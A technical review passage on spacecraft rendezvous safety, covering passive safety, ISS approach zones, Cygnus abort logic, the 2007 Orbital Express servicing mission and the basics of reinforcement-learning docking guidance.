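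A tumbling target is the hardest case for these planners. Behrendt and colleagues assume that the target keeps a fixed orientation relative to its orbit. Maier and colleagues leave out the phase in which ClearSpace-1 must match PROBA-1's rotation, because their controller plans only position.

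## Keeping a failure from becoming a collision

A planner usually assumes that its next burn will happen. If the flight computer restarts or a valve sticks shut, the chaser coasts along whatever path its current velocity gives it. Passive safety is a condition on that coast. If thrusting stops at any time t, then for every drift time τ up to a limit T,

d(t, τ) > r

Here d is the chaser's distance from the target after it has drifted for a time τ, and r is the radius of the keep-out zone, a volume around the target that the chaser may enter only under stated conditions. For the outer zone around the International Space Station, T is 24 hours.

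Plans rarely meet this condition unless they are designed to. In simulations for *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025), a chaser started about 120 m from a target with a 25 m keep-out zone and flew one of six manoeuvres, such as circling the target or flying past it. A plan counted as safe only if the chaser could drift safely for a full orbit after any burn, whether the thrusters had delivered all of that burn, part of it or none. Plans made without this requirement passed in 0 to 2.3 per cent of cases, depending on the manoeuvre. Even when the waypoints were safe places to drift, the transfers between them were usually not.

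### Separating the orbits

When measurements stop, the uncertainty in the chaser's position grows fastest along the track, as Sunderland and colleagues point out. A safe drift path should therefore not depend on the along-track distance. Suppose the chaser and target have equal orbital periods, and the chaser's position in metres is

x = 100 cos nt

y = y_c − 200 sin nt

z = 150 sin nt

This path satisfies the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations with the thrusters off. Viewed along the direction of flight, the chaser traces an oval around the target, 200 m high and 300 m wide. Its distance from the target's track is √(x² + z²), which never falls below 100 m. That distance doesn't depend on y_c, the along-track centre of the motion, so the chaser stays at least 100 m from the target even if y_c is unknown. Entering this path from a hold point on the target's orbit takes a velocity change of only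 about 0.22 m/s.

The timing of the two oscillations matters as much as their size. The chaser has to be farthest to the side when it passes through the target's height. If the cross-track motion is 30° out of step, the minimum separation falls to about 80 m. If it is 90° out of step, the chaser crosses the target's track twice per orbit, and only the uncertain along-track distance separates them. *Unified Relative Orbital Element Framework for Eccentric Formation Flying* (2026) gives a formula for the minimum separation on elliptical orbits that also has no along-track term.

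Drag affects the two craft differently unless they have the same ratio of area to mass. If it leaves the chaser's orbit 10 m lower on average, the chaser gains 94 m on the target per orbit. At that rate, a chaser parked 1 km behind its target on the same orbit would reach it in about 17 hours. On the oval path, the chaser would drift past the target, staying at least 90 m away, but drag keeps widening the height difference, so someone must eventually correct it. The Earth's flattened shape also slowly shifts the timing of the oscillations, but much less if the two orbits have the same inclination.

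A navigation error when the chaser enters the path has a similarly uneven effect. A velocity error of 1 cm/s along the track moves the chaser 171 m per orbit in that direction, but never more than 36 m up or down. The offsets therefore only have to exceed the largest likely error in the other two directions, which is much easier than exceeding the error along the track.

None of this helps if a thruster sticks open, because the chaser is then no longer drifting. A 1-newton thruster moves a 500 kg chaser about 90 m in five minutes. *Fault-tolerant Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft* (Stöckner, Roque and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller for a craft with a thruster stuck at a constant force. It is designed for cases where the remaining thrusters can cancel the resulting rotation but not necessarily the push, so the craft may accelerate continuously. The controller also needs data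 on which thruster has failed and how hard it is pushing.

### Zones around the space station

The International Space Station has two nested approach zones. The outer one, the approach ellipsoid, measures 4 by 2 km, with its long axis along the station's orbital track, according to the Planetary Society's *International Space Station approach zones*. The inner one, the keep-out sphere, has a radius of 200 m, though the Planetary Society gives that figure as its width. A NASA presentation traces the ellipsoid to the mid-1990s, when the European and Japanese space agencies proposed building their own supply ships and needed common rules that left them free to design their own trajectories.

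*A Fault Management Strategy for Autonomous Rendezvous and Capture with the ISS* (Sargent, Mitchell and colleagues, 2011) lists the rules for Cygnus, an uncrewed cargo ship that approaches the station from below.

| Zone | Size | To enter, Cygnus needs | Before permission, a free drift must stay outside for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approach ellipsoid | 4 km along the track, 2 km across | Authority to proceed with the approach burn | 24 hours |
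| Keep-out sphere | 200 m radius | Authority to proceed from the 250 m hold point | 4 orbits, about 6 hours |

Inside the sphere, Cygnus must stay within an approach corridor and at least 1.829 m (six feet) from every part of the station except the robotic arm that catches it. Even the approach burn that takes it into the ellipsoid must leave it on a path that misses the sphere.

Cygnus satisfies the 24-hour rule by waiting on orbits 4 km and then 1.4 km below the station. If it misses the approach burn at 1.4 km, it passes 400 m beneath the ellipsoid and pulls ahead by 13 km per orbit. Drag is uncertain and could slow or reverse such a drift, so the designers chose a larger height difference than they would otherwise need, which often uses more propellant.

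Approaching from below also helps prevent a collision. If Cygnus loses thrust at the 250 m hold point, it falls away and is 9.4 km ahead of the station one orbit later. If it is climbing when the thrust stops, it still falls back before reaching the station's height as long as its speed is below √7·nr, where n is the station's orbital angular rate and r is Cygnus's distance below the station. That limit is about 0.7 m/s at 250 m but only 0.03 m/s at 10 m.

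Cygnus has hold points at 250, 30 and 10 m. SpaceX's cargo ship, Dragon, used the same distances, and Spaceflight Now's *Dragon rendezvous profile* describes astronauts checking, when Dragon was at 250 m, that they could order it to hold or abort. For other servicing missions, a standard from JAXA, the Japanese space agency, leaves the shape of the keep-out zone open but requires its size to allow for the accuracy of the orbit and attitude data. The zone offers no protection if the chaser's position is uncertain by more than the distance between the zone's edge and the target.

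### When to abort, and in which direction

Onboard software has to predict a violation early enough to prevent it. Each time Kruger and colleagues' software gets a new position estimate, it projects the chaser's path twice, with and without the planned burns. It orders an escape if the smallest predicted separation falls below a set limit at a set level of confidence. The projection without burns tests passive safety, and the one with burns can reveal a plan that has become dangerous since the software made it.

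Distance alone is a poor measure of risk because 100 m is ample if the position is known to within 5 m but worrying if it is known only to within 80 m. Sunderland and colleagues therefore also divide the distance by its uncertainty and calculate a probability of collision. The usual probability formula assumes that two objects pass each other quickly in nearly straight lines, which is doubtful near a target, and they left checking this to later work. If a planned transfer is too risky, their software can add a stop on a passively safe orbit along the way.

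Kruger and colleagues calculate the escape burn with a formula. The chaser makes a single burn as soon as it can, which puts it on a path that keeps a minimum radial and cross-track separation from the target and drifts steadily away along the track. A formula is fast and always gives an answer, whereas a numerical planner might not find one in time.

The simplest abort is to shut off the thrusters, but whether that works depends on range. Suppose a chaser approaches straight from behind at 0.5 m/s and shuts off its thrusters at 200 m. The orbital effect described at the start lifts it as it moves forwards, so it passes over the target, coming no closer than about 77 m, and then falls behind. If it instead shuts them off at 5 m, having slowed to 0.05 m/s, it rises only 55 cm in the 100 seconds or so it takes to reach the target, and the two collide.

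At 5 m the chaser therefore needs a burn, but the wrong burn can also cause a collision. Turning to point an engine may swing a solar panel into the target, and exhaust may push or damage the target. If the target is tumbling at 3° per second, a panel tip 3 m from its centre moves at 0.16 m/s, faster than a chaser backing away at 0.1 m/s. There is also little time to work out what has gone wrong, because the stuck 1-newton thruster would push a stationary chaser across those 5 m in just over a minute.

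Aborting too readily also has drawbacks. The Orbital Express abort of May 2007 avoided a collision but left the two satellites kilometres apart, and every retreat uses propellant that the next attempt may need.

### How Cygnus decides whether to trust its sensors

Orbital Sciences, which had built DART, also built Cygnus and designed its fault management with much more attention to bad navigation data. Four flight computers vote on each command before it reaches the thrusters. The ship navigates by comparing its GPS measurements with the station's until lidar takes over at about 700 m. Separate Kalman filters process the GPS and lidar data, so the software can compare the two results before using lidar for guidance.

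Each measurement must pass three checks. The sensor tests itself, then the software compares the measurement with others of the same kind, and finally the filter rejects the measurement if it differs too much from the filter's prediction.

Comparing sensors is simple when they all measure the same thing. Suppose three lidars give ranges of 250.0, 250.1 and 253.0 m. Their average is 251.03 m, and they differ from it by −1.03, −0.93 and 1.97 m. The software adds the squares of these differences and compares the sum with a threshold based on the normal noise. With noise of 0.3 m and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 0.41 m². The sum is 5.8 m², so the software reports a fault and attributes it to the third lidar, which has the largest difference. With only two lidars, the software could detect the disagreement but couldn't identify the faulty one.

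A single bad reading doesn't disqualify a sensor. In one example, a gyroscope goes on probation after three bad readings out of four, returns to normal after a good one, and is marked as permanently failed if the errors come back. Engineers set the thresholds high enough to avoid too many false alarms, but low enough that undetected errors don't break the safety rules in simulation.

Comparing receivers can't reveal an error they share, such as a fault in a GPS satellite's clock, so the software also checks whether the signals reaching each receiver agree. A receiver needs four satellites to find its position and time, a fifth to detect a bad signal and a sixth to identify it.

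### The corridor and the two Cygnus aborts

Cygnus uses this checked estimate to decide when to abort, unless an operator orders an abort first. For each phase of the approach, engineers defined a safe corridor that limits both position and velocity. A height and a speed that are each acceptable can still be dangerous together, so the corridor also limits the difference in orbital size, Δa = 4x + 2ẏ/n. The along-track drift rate is −1.5nΔa, so limiting Δa directly limits drift.

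Sargent and colleagues started with a corridor that left a margin around 1,000 simulated approaches, then widened it in each direction as far as an abort from its edge was still known to be safe. A corridor drawn around the normal trajectory alone would trigger unnecessary aborts, and one drawn around the station might trigger them too late.

In an emergency, Cygnus uses one of two stored abort burns instead of calculating a new one. Before it has permission to leave the 250 m hold point, it uses "Abort Below", a backward burn that drops it beneath the station and carries it ahead. After that it uses "Abort Above", which combines a forward burn with a strong push away from the station. The burn changes because the rules require that, inside the sphere, the distance to the station start growing at once and keep growing, and a backward burn alone wouldn't stop a ship that was still climbing.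 "Abort Above" takes Cygnus down and forwards, then up in front of the station and eventually behind it.

Both aborts must take Cygnus out of the ellipsoid within 90 minutes and keep it out for at least 24 hours. An abort was especially critical just after Cygnus left the 250 m hold point and when it was close to the robotic arm.

To verify the corridor, engineers took sample states on its edge, applied the abort burn and simulated the next 24 hours with drag. Samples can miss the worst case, so they also treated the whole corridor as one many-sided shape in position and velocity, and moved the shape forward with the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations. These equations are linear, so every state inside the original shape ends up inside the moved one, and a single calculation covers every starting point. The equations leave out drag, so the engineers had to check its effect with the detailed simulations.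 In the early part of the flight, the simulated paths stayed inside the predicted shape.

The paper concludes that these measures "guarantee" a safe abort at all times. The evidence is good for the faults the engineers simulated, including two successive sensor failures, but a guarantee also requires that they thought of every important fault.

### Allowing for navigation errors and weak thrusters

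Newer planners include the uncertainty in the safety condition itself. Down, Plaks and colleagues (2026), in *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, describe software for CAPSTONE 02, a pair of small NASA spacecraft due to launch towards the Moon in late 2027. At each moment the software calculates a region that should contain the chaser with 99 per cent probability, and the whole region has to stay outside a 200 m sphere for 48 hours of drift. In one direction, that means

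predicted distance − 3.37σ > 200 m

where σ is the uncertainty in that direction. If σ is 50 m, the predicted path can come no closer than 368 m.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the burns. Even a very small burn has a typical error of 2.8 mm/s, which grows to about 240 m in 24 hours on the slow, nearly straight part of the orbit far from the Moon. The chaser therefore aims to miss by a wide margin at first, then aims closer with each correction as errors have less time to grow. When it arrives, it deliberately keeps some outward speed. After a 20 cm/s braking burn, the thruster error alone means it must keep about 17 mm/s for a 99 per cent chance of not drifting inwards.

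The software first solves a simplified convex problem, then checks the answer with a more exact model. If it finds a violation, it adds a constraint for that moment and solves again. If that fails too, it assumes a larger burn error, which keeps the chaser farther away. Each calculation took less than a second. Down and colleagues report that the constraints held in 100 simulated approaches far from the Moon and 100 near it. With 100 successes in each set, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

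*Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (2025) plans a similar approach to Gateway, the lunar station from which NASA has since shifted its focus. It allows for thruster error, noise in distance and closing-speed measurements, and error in the chaser's arrival on the lunar orbit. Until the chaser enters a 10 km sphere around the station, a 24-hour drift must miss that sphere. From then until the final phase, the drift must miss a smaller keep-out sphere. *Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control for Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit spacecraft rendezvous* (2025) compared guidance that allowed for thruster errors with a version that didn't, and found that the safer version used more propellant.

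Close to the target, passive safety often becomes impossible, since a docking path has to lead to contact. *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) therefore requires the chaser to be able to drift safely only while it is beyond a set distance. Within that distance, it must always be able to escape with its remaining thrusters after a partial failure. The method works backwards from safe states to find every state from which the chaser can still reach one. It covers thrust losses only up to a limit that engineers choose beforehand, and the number of cases grows quickly as more thrusters fail. A craft with 16 thrusters has 16 possible single-thruster failures and 120 possible two-thruster failures.

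*Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics* (2016) favors escape burns even where drifting would be safe, because they allow a wider choice of efficient paths. This is reasonable for a large craft with spare thrusters but riskier for small satellites built from commercial parts. Sudden shutdowns are increasingly common in such satellites, according to *Passively-Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Optimal Control with Application to Distributed Space Systems* (2022).

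A chaser that loses some thrust can still complete its mission if it has plenty of time. *Temporal Attention-Enhanced Mixture-of-Experts Guidance for Multi-Revolution Low-Thrust Rendezvous* (2026) simulated a chaser whose electric thruster had lost 20 per cent of its force. The chaser completed all 600 missions, averaging 319 m/s of delta-v and 9.4 days, which was 5.9 per cent more delta-v and 32 per cent more time than at full thrust. The simulations tested whether it could reach its destination, not whether it could avoid a collision, and a chaser 5 m from its target can't take a third longer to brake.

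### When the position estimate is wrong

Corridor checks, escape burns and 99 per cent margins all depend on an estimate of the chaser's position. DART's collision avoidance used the same faulty estimate as its guidance, and a statistical margin would have helped only if the filter's estimated uncertainty had reflected the error. The error at impact was about 130 m, so a 3.37σ margin would have covered it only if the filter's estimated standard deviation had been at least 39 m.

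Three copies of DART's GPS receiver would not have solved the problem either, because all three would have had the same software bug and agreed with one another. Cygnus is better protected because its lidar and GPS work on different principles, although the lidar filter takes its first estimate from the GPS filter. Independence is harder to achieve with an uncooperative target. For example, two cameras that calculate distance from the same 3D model of the target will both be wrong if the model is the wrong size.

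Passive safety depends less on continuous good navigation, because the chaser needs an accurate estimate only when it enters a safe path. There is usually time to check that estimate against ground tracking, and afterwards the chaser can lose every sensor and still miss the target. But this protection requires the thrusters to stop, and DART's kept firing in response to false data. A passively safe path would have helped DART only if something had shut them off.

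Deciding when to abort can be much simpler than navigating. A separate rangefinder could shut off the thrusters whenever its distance reading differed from the main estimate by more than a set amount, even if there were no way to tell which was right. Far from the target, on a passively safe path, shutting off the thrusters is enough. In the last few metres, coasting leads to contact, so the chaser has to steer away, and the second sensor must be good enough to steer by.

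Without an independent measurement, engineers need a reliable limit on the error that is small enough to be useful. DART's designers had a limit of 2 m/s for the error in the GPS receiver's velocity, but an uncorrected error of that size puts the position off by 200 m in 100 seconds. Simulations can't supply the limit if they leave out the error. One of the Cygnus rules requires 99.73 per cent of trajectories to stay outside the ellipsoid, with 50 per cent confidence, which 257 simulated flights without a failure would demonstrate. But if the simulated receiver is perfect, as DART's was, no number of simulated flights can reveal a fault in the real one. Likewise, the filters that engineers place around neural controllers can block a dangerous command only if they have a sound estimate of the chaser's position.

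## Running a whole servicing mission onboard: Orbital Express

Orbital Express, a $300 million DARPA mission flown in 2007, combined navigation, guidance, abort and capture in one onboard sequence. Its chaser could undock from its target, back away, return and recapture it without a command from the ground. DARPA's launch fact sheet, *Orbital Express* (2007), attributes the military interest to the fact that a satellite that can refuel can change orbit more freely, for example to spend longer over a ground target or to make it harder for people to time their activities around its passes.

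Boeing built the chaser, ASTRO, which weighed about 1,100 kg with fuel and had a robotic arm. Ball Aerospace built the 224 kg target, NextSat, which stood in for both a customer needing service and a depot holding fuel and spare parts. NextSat could turn itself but had no thrusters, so ASTRO did all the manoeuvring. The two satellites launched joined together on 8 March.

ASTRO almost failed on its first day, but controllers used its client, NextSat, to save it. ASTRO turned by changing the speed of its reaction wheels. To save space, its builders had mounted one wheel the opposite way round from usual, but nobody had changed the software to match. According to eoPortal's *STP-1 (Space Test Program-1) / Orbital Express*, when ASTRO was supposed to turn towards the Sun, it turned away and ended up spinning at about 5° per second. Attempts to correct the problem made it worse. Within 22 hours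 of launch, the batteries were nearly empty and ASTRO had stopped communicating. Controllers then commanded NextSat to turn the joined pair towards the Sun, which recharged both satellites within one orbit. They identified the reversed wheel on 10 March and sent a software correction three days later.

### Planning on the ground

DARPA required ASTRO to fly by itself whenever the satellites were apart. According to *Flight Dynamics and GN&C for Spacecraft Servicing Missions* (Naasz, Zimpfer and colleagues), people on the ground could only monitor and override it. But people still planned what ASTRO would do each day, and *Leveraging Multiple Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Improve the Responsiveness in Operations Planning* (Knight, Chouinard and colleagues, 2014) describes how.

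Planning began about four weeks before each day of operations. One group worked out the trajectory, the lighting and the times when the satellites would be in view of ground stations. A second group, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), assigned the communication periods, checked power and memory, and sent commands to ASTRO. This group used a scheduling program called ASPEN, because a single day's plan had thousands of actions and hundreds of constraints, too many to check by hand. ASPEN first placed activities in the available times, starting with the earliest deadlines, and then repaired conflicts, such as two activities that together needed too much power.

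The planners could not know some facts until ASTRO had tried a task, such as how many attempts it would take to purge the propellant lines. They could mark such a value as uncertain, and ASPEN would make a separate plan for every combination of possible values. If purging might take one or two attempts and a piece of equipment might be in any of three modes, ASPEN made six plans. The team then requested enough radio contacts to cover all the plans, plus extra, because it expected to lose about a fifth of its contacts. There were never more than 32 plans, partly so that people could inspect each one. By the day before a flight, usually only one plan was left.

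The written procedures mixed human actions on the ground with machine actions in space. Each step listed who was responsible, what to do, how to verify it and how long it should take. Because procedures could change within hours of the planning deadline, JPL wrote a program that converted them into models for ASPEN.

The flight director estimated that ASPEN shortened the mission by 26 per cent, halved the daily planning staff and cut planning errors by 35 per cent. Knight and colleagues estimated that the system saved $10.4 million and cost less than $1 million. These figures are rough because nobody planned a comparable mission by hand, and the people reporting them had built the system. ASPEN also did only part of the work, and *Planning and Scheduling Challenges for Orbital Express* (2009), by the same JPL team, credits Boeing with most of the mission's planning.

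### The mission manager and its autonomy levels

Draper Laboratory's mission manager directed ASTRO's operations. For each command from the ground, an onboard sequencer called Timeliner ran a set of scripts containing loops and "if" statements. The JPL team copied the scripts' logic into ASPEN to predict how much power ASTRO would use and when it would need to communicate. They could do this because the sequence for a normal day was largely predictable. ASTRO's behaviour was therefore close to a fixed, though elaborate, script unless something failed, which was when its ability to choose between actions mattered most.

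The same sequence could run with more or fewer stops for authority to proceed. The first propellant and battery transfers, in April, ran at the lowest levels of autonomy, with several such stops. According to a Boeing release quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *Orbital Express*, the team used them to watch and evaluate each operation. Later operations had fewer stops, and the highest levels of autonomy had none.

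At Autonomy Level 4, ground control "simply witnesses the operation", according to Boeing's mission log, reproduced in *DARPA's Orbital Express Encounters Serious Sensor Flight Computer Anomaly* (Cowing, 2007). Public descriptions of the lower levels mention only that they had more stops for approval. Boeing's numbering differs from the NASA scale of Proud and colleagues, on which a Level 4 operation would score between 4 and 7 for acting while controllers could intervene, and 8 while ASTRO was out of contact.

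### From separation to capture

The satellites first flew separately on 5 May, at Level 4. Boeing engineers sent the command to begin at about 6 p.m. local time, and ASTRO separated from NextSat more than five hours later, at 11:22 p.m., as predicted. ASTRO backed away to about 10 m, held that distance for one orbit, then returned and captured NextSat within two minutes of the predicted time. ASTRO used about half the propellant planners had allowed.

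*Orbital Express duo split apart, rejoin autonomously* (Clark, 2007) reports that ASTRO was out of contact with controllers for most of this. But according to the log, ASTRO was to wait at 10 m until "communication constraints" were met. It needed no permission to dock, and the wait was presumably there so that people could watch the capture and stop it if necessary.

ASTRO could dock without relying on momentum, by holding its position within about 10 cm of NextSat while a motor closed three metal fingers around NextSat's half of the docking mechanism. The fingertips slid into grooves on NextSat, which kept it from floating away, then caught on ledges and pulled the satellites together. Spring-loaded pins entered tapered cups to correct large misalignments, and a second set of cones and cups aligned the satellites more precisely. The motor kept pulling until a torque sensor showed that the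 joint was tight enough.

On 22 June, ASTRO instead captured NextSat with its arm. It withdrew to 4 km behind NextSat, returned to 1 km and then to 120 m, and waited there for one orbit. It then moved in to 60 m, entered the approach corridor in front of NextSat's docking mechanism and extended the arm. Once the satellites were less than 1 m apart, the arm gripped NextSat and moved it into position for the three fingers to close. The arm then released NextSat and folded away.

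NextSat kept facing the Sun during this approach, so in the target-centred frame its approach corridor swept around it once every 94 minutes. At 60 m from NextSat, ASTRO had to move sideways at about 7 cm/s to stay in the corridor. A target that kept the same side towards the Earth would have been easier to approach.

### Moving propellant and parts

To transfer propellant, the satellites first had to connect their fluid couplers, one on each side of the joint. ASTRO then purged the lines and moved the hydrazine by pump or by gas pressure. In the first transfer, on 1 April, it sent 14.6 kg to NextSat. In a pump test, it transferred 8.7 kg against a target of 7.7 kg, and the team then pumped propellant back.

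For a battery transfer, the arm gripped a fixture on the battery, pulled it out of its bay on ASTRO and carried it to a matching bay on NextSat. The software used camera images to correct the arm's movement. NextSat could then connect the battery to its own power system. The arm made the first battery transfer on 6 April. Later transfers, made after the satellites had separated and docked again, tested whether the software could find the battery's position again.

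ASTRO also removed and replaced one of its own sensor computers. The computer and the battery had fixtures made for the arm, so neither test involved opening up a satellite or handling a part not designed for replacement in orbit.

### The six free flights

*Orbital Express Program Summary* (Leinz, 2012) counts fifteen propellant transfers, eight component transfers and six rendezvous exercises, with distances from 12 m to more than 400 km. eoPortal lists seven battery transfers, so the eighth component transfer would be the computer. ASTRO captured NextSat five times, three times directly and twice with the arm. The last column of the table below lists reported help from the ground beyond planning, starting and monitoring the exercise.

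| Dates in 2007 | What ASTRO did | Capture | Help from the ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 May | Backed away to about 10 m and returned | Direct | None reported |
| 11–19 May | Backed away to 30 m, aborted on the way back, drifted up to 6 km away and returned | Direct | Dealt with a computer failure and planned the return |
| 16 June | Flew around NextSat | Direct | None reported |
| 22 June | Returned from 4 km | Arm | None reported |
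| 27 June–2 July | Returned from 7 km and flew around NextSat | Arm | Helped align the docking ports |
| 16–19 July | Returned from more than 400 km to within 1 km | None | Supplied NextSat's position |

Boeing (2007) announced that the mission had "met or exceeded all of its test objectives". Leinz, who worked for Boeing, later reported that it met all 23 of its requirements and 25 of its 26 goals.

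The team originally planned seven free-flight exercises but cut the number to five because, as Naasz and colleagues explain, the May failure had accidentally covered some of the remaining objectives. It later added the July exercise, which ended with the satellites in separate orbits.

### The computer failure of 11 May

In the second exercise, ASTRO backed away to just over 30 m and was holding at 10 m on its return when one of its computers, AC-2, failed. AC-2 processed data from the rendezvous sensors and passed the results to the navigation software. Clark (2007), in *Computer problem interrupts satellite servicing demo*, reports that losing this data triggered an automatic abort. DARPA spokeswoman Jan Walker said the fault protection was programmed "above all else" to avoid a collision with NextSat.

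ASTRO retreated to a hold point 120 m away. The video guidance sensor tracked NextSat's reflectors until the satellites were 54 m apart, when the angle between them became too large. If AC-2 was no longer passing on the sensor's measurements, ASTRO must have flown at least part of the retreat using predictions alone.

As the ground team began to respond, ASTRO's control software went into free drift, a mode in which it did not try to hold the spacecraft's position. Walker did not say whether people or the onboard software had commanded the change. By the drift rule, a leftover speed of 1 cm/s along the track opens a gap of 2.6 km in a day. ASTRO and NextSat spent the next eight days between 1 and 6 km apart, and amateur observers could see the gap.

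Recovery was harder at this distance because the exercise had been planned for 30 m, and ASTRO had lost its relative navigation. The team considered using the video guidance sensor to measure only NextSat's direction, as DART's sensor had done. But Howard and colleagues report that ASTRO's navigation filters could not accept direction readings from that sensor without the rest of its tracking data.

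Engineers tried and failed to restart AC-2, then switched to AC-3, a spare computer carried so that the arm could practise replacing it. *Satellite in-space servicing demo mission a success* (Clark, 2007) quotes Fred Kennedy, DARPA's manager for the mission, as saying that the fault returned several times before the spare took over. AC-3 remained the main sensor computer for the rest of the mission.

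Controllers also had to plan a path back to NextSat. "After that, it was all ASTRO's show," Kennedy said (Clark, 2007). ASTRO flew the planned path to within about 120 m of NextSat, entered the docking corridor and docked on 19 May without further input from the ground.

The team then stopped free flights for nearly a month to study the failure. It found where in the computer the fault had occurred and which process had hung, but not the cause. Walker had suggested that radiation might have caused it, since a high-energy particle can lock up a circuit. In July, Kennedy said the team was "still a bit mystified", although AC-2 had shown no further problems by then.

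The onboard software detected the fault, broke off the approach and later flew the return. People chose the replacement computer, planned the return and decided when it was safe to resume the mission. The abort is strong evidence that onboard fault protection can prevent a collision when data suddenly stops, but weaker evidence that it can do so when data keeps arriving but is wrong, as happened on DART.

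### How autonomous the mission was

Boeing (2007) called the 5 May flight "fully autonomous" in a separate release. That is a fair description of the flight itself, since ASTRO navigated, manoeuvred and captured NextSat without help. But it leaves out the weeks of ground planning before the flight, in which people worked through the task in detail, and the control team of nearly 40 people at Kirtland Air Force Base.

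The claim is harder to defend for some of the later flights. Leinz lists a "fully autonomous" rendezvous from more than 400 km among the mission's firsts, but SpaceNews reports that ASTRO lost sight of NextSat at 310 km and that controllers had to send it NextSat's approximate position from military tracking data. ASTRO then found NextSat with its own sensors and flew back. This was a small intervention, and a chaser often needs a starting position when its target is beyond sensor range, but ASTRO could not obtain that information itself.

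The last capture also needed help. eoPortal describes the exercise as "completely autonomous", but Clark reported on 4 July that controllers briefly intervened to align the docking ports after the arm had caught NextSat. Leaving this out gives a misleading picture of how reliable the automatic system was, because a servicer has to make physical contact in exactly the right place at that point.

NextSat's design made the task easier. It had half of the docking mechanism, a matching fluid coupler, a battery bay, a fixture for the arm to grip and reflectors for the video guidance sensor. It also kept itself pointed in a known direction. NextSat was therefore a cooperative client in the sense used here, although Boeing claimed that ASTRO worked without navigation help from it. Boeing's claim means only that NextSat did not send position data during the approach.

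ASTRO could do some of its work without these aids. Boeing's Vis-STAR software used camera images to estimate the target's direction and distance, and could also estimate its orientation if the target had enough distinctive features. An infrared camera and a laser rangefinder also worked without reflectors. Naasz and colleagues write that this system could guide ASTRO from long range to capture without special features on the client, but they also report that ASTRO's close-range camera system used a special visual target on NextSat. The flights therefore show that ASTRO could find and approach a satellite without such aids, but not that it could capture one without them.

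NASA planned a robotic mission to the Hubble Space Telescope in which ground controllers would have a larger role than in Orbital Express. Hubble had fittings that a robot could grip, but no reflectors to guide an automatic docking, and it might have been tumbling by the time a servicer arrived. In the design that Naasz and colleagues describe, people would choose a list of tasks for the onboard software to carry out. If Hubble was tumbling, the chaser would measure its rotation from a passively safe orbit, and controllers would work out the approach. The chaser would then wait at several points on the way in for authority to proceed. Controllers had this larger role because the target was less predictable, and probably also because Hubble was far more valuable than NextSat. Astronauts carried out the final servicing mission instead, in 2009.

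NASA wanted to use ASTRO between July and September 2007 to capture a harder target, MidSTAR-1, a small US Naval Academy satellite that had launched on the same rocket. MidSTAR-1 was a better stand-in than NextSat for a container of Martian soil, which NASA hoped a spacecraft would one day collect in orbit around Mars. A NASA spokesman said the agency had decided not to pay for the extension. Doug McCuistion, who ran its Mars programme, said NASA had been willing to pay but had been told that the Air Force needed the control centre. Kennedy said he knew of no pressure to leave. DARPA shut down ASTRO and NextSat on 21 and 22 July, before ASTRO had attempted to capture any satellite other than NextSat, which was built for that purpose.

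## Guidance learned by neural networks

Engineers wrote the rules that ASTRO followed, including how far to retreat after a sensor failure. To get learned guidance, they instead write a simulator and a scoring rule, and a training program adjusts a neural network until it scores well. The trained network is a policy, meaning a function that turns the chaser's current state or sensor data into a command. It is usually small and quick to run, but engineers can't work out its behaviour by reading its weights, as they could by reading a script.

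Early studies each addressed one narrow task. In 2019, Broida and Linares trained a policy for rendezvous among obstacles. In 2021, Hovell and Ulrich published a learned guidance method for proximity operations, and Oestreich, Linares and Gondhalekar trained a policy to dock with a rotating target.

### Training on simulated dockings

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In a simple docking task, the state is six numbers, the chaser's position and velocity relative to the target. The action is the thrust along each of three axes. After every step, the simulator returns a reward, a number that is higher when things are going well. An episode starts from a random position and ends when the chaser docks, crashes, drifts too far away or runs out of time. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

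G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A poor choice of the discount factor γ can ruin training. In *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, Eddy, Ward and colleagues (2026) simulated a capsule docking with the International Space Station. Their simulator ran at 20 steps per second, so a six-minute approach had 7,200 steps. With γ at 0.995, a docking bonus on the last step would be multiplied by 0.995⁷²⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and would have no effect on training. They switched to one decision per second and set γ to 0.997, which raised the multiplier to 0.34.

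Most of the recent studies use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy. During training it outputs a range of likely thrusts instead of a single one, so the chaser tries slightly different actions in similar situations. The critic estimates V(s), the total reward to expect from state s onwards. After each step, the program calculates how much better things went than the critic had predicted:

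δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic values the current state at 40. The chaser loses 1 point for using fuel and reaches a state s′ valued at 45. With γ at 0.99, δ is −1 + 44.55 − 40, or 3.55, so the burn was better than expected. PPO calculates the action's advantage, A, by adding the δ values from later steps to this one, with shrinking weights.

The program then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If ρ is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises the average of

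min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The clip function limits ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, making a good action more likely improves the objective only until its probability has risen by 20 per cent. Without this limit, a few lucky episodes could cause a large change that wrecks a working policy. PPO uses a great deal of simulation because it needs new episodes flown with the new policy after each update.

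The order of the training episodes also matters. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained with PPO for Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the space station. Training began with a half-metre move and no rotation, then widened the range of positions, orientations and robot masses over 22 levels. In simulation, the resulting policy reached its goal in about 92 per cent of trials, compared with about 10 per cent for a policy trained without these stages.

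### How a bad reward produces bad flying

Engineers have to put everything they want into the reward. A simple one for docking, added up over an episode, might be

R = (d₀ − d₁) + 100D − aΔv − bv_c − cT

The first part is the distance gained in metres, from d₀ at the start to d₁ at the end. D is 1 if the chaser makes contact and 0 otherwise. The other terms subtract points for the total delta-v, the contact speed v_c, and the time T, in seconds, spent in the keep-out zone outside the approach corridor.

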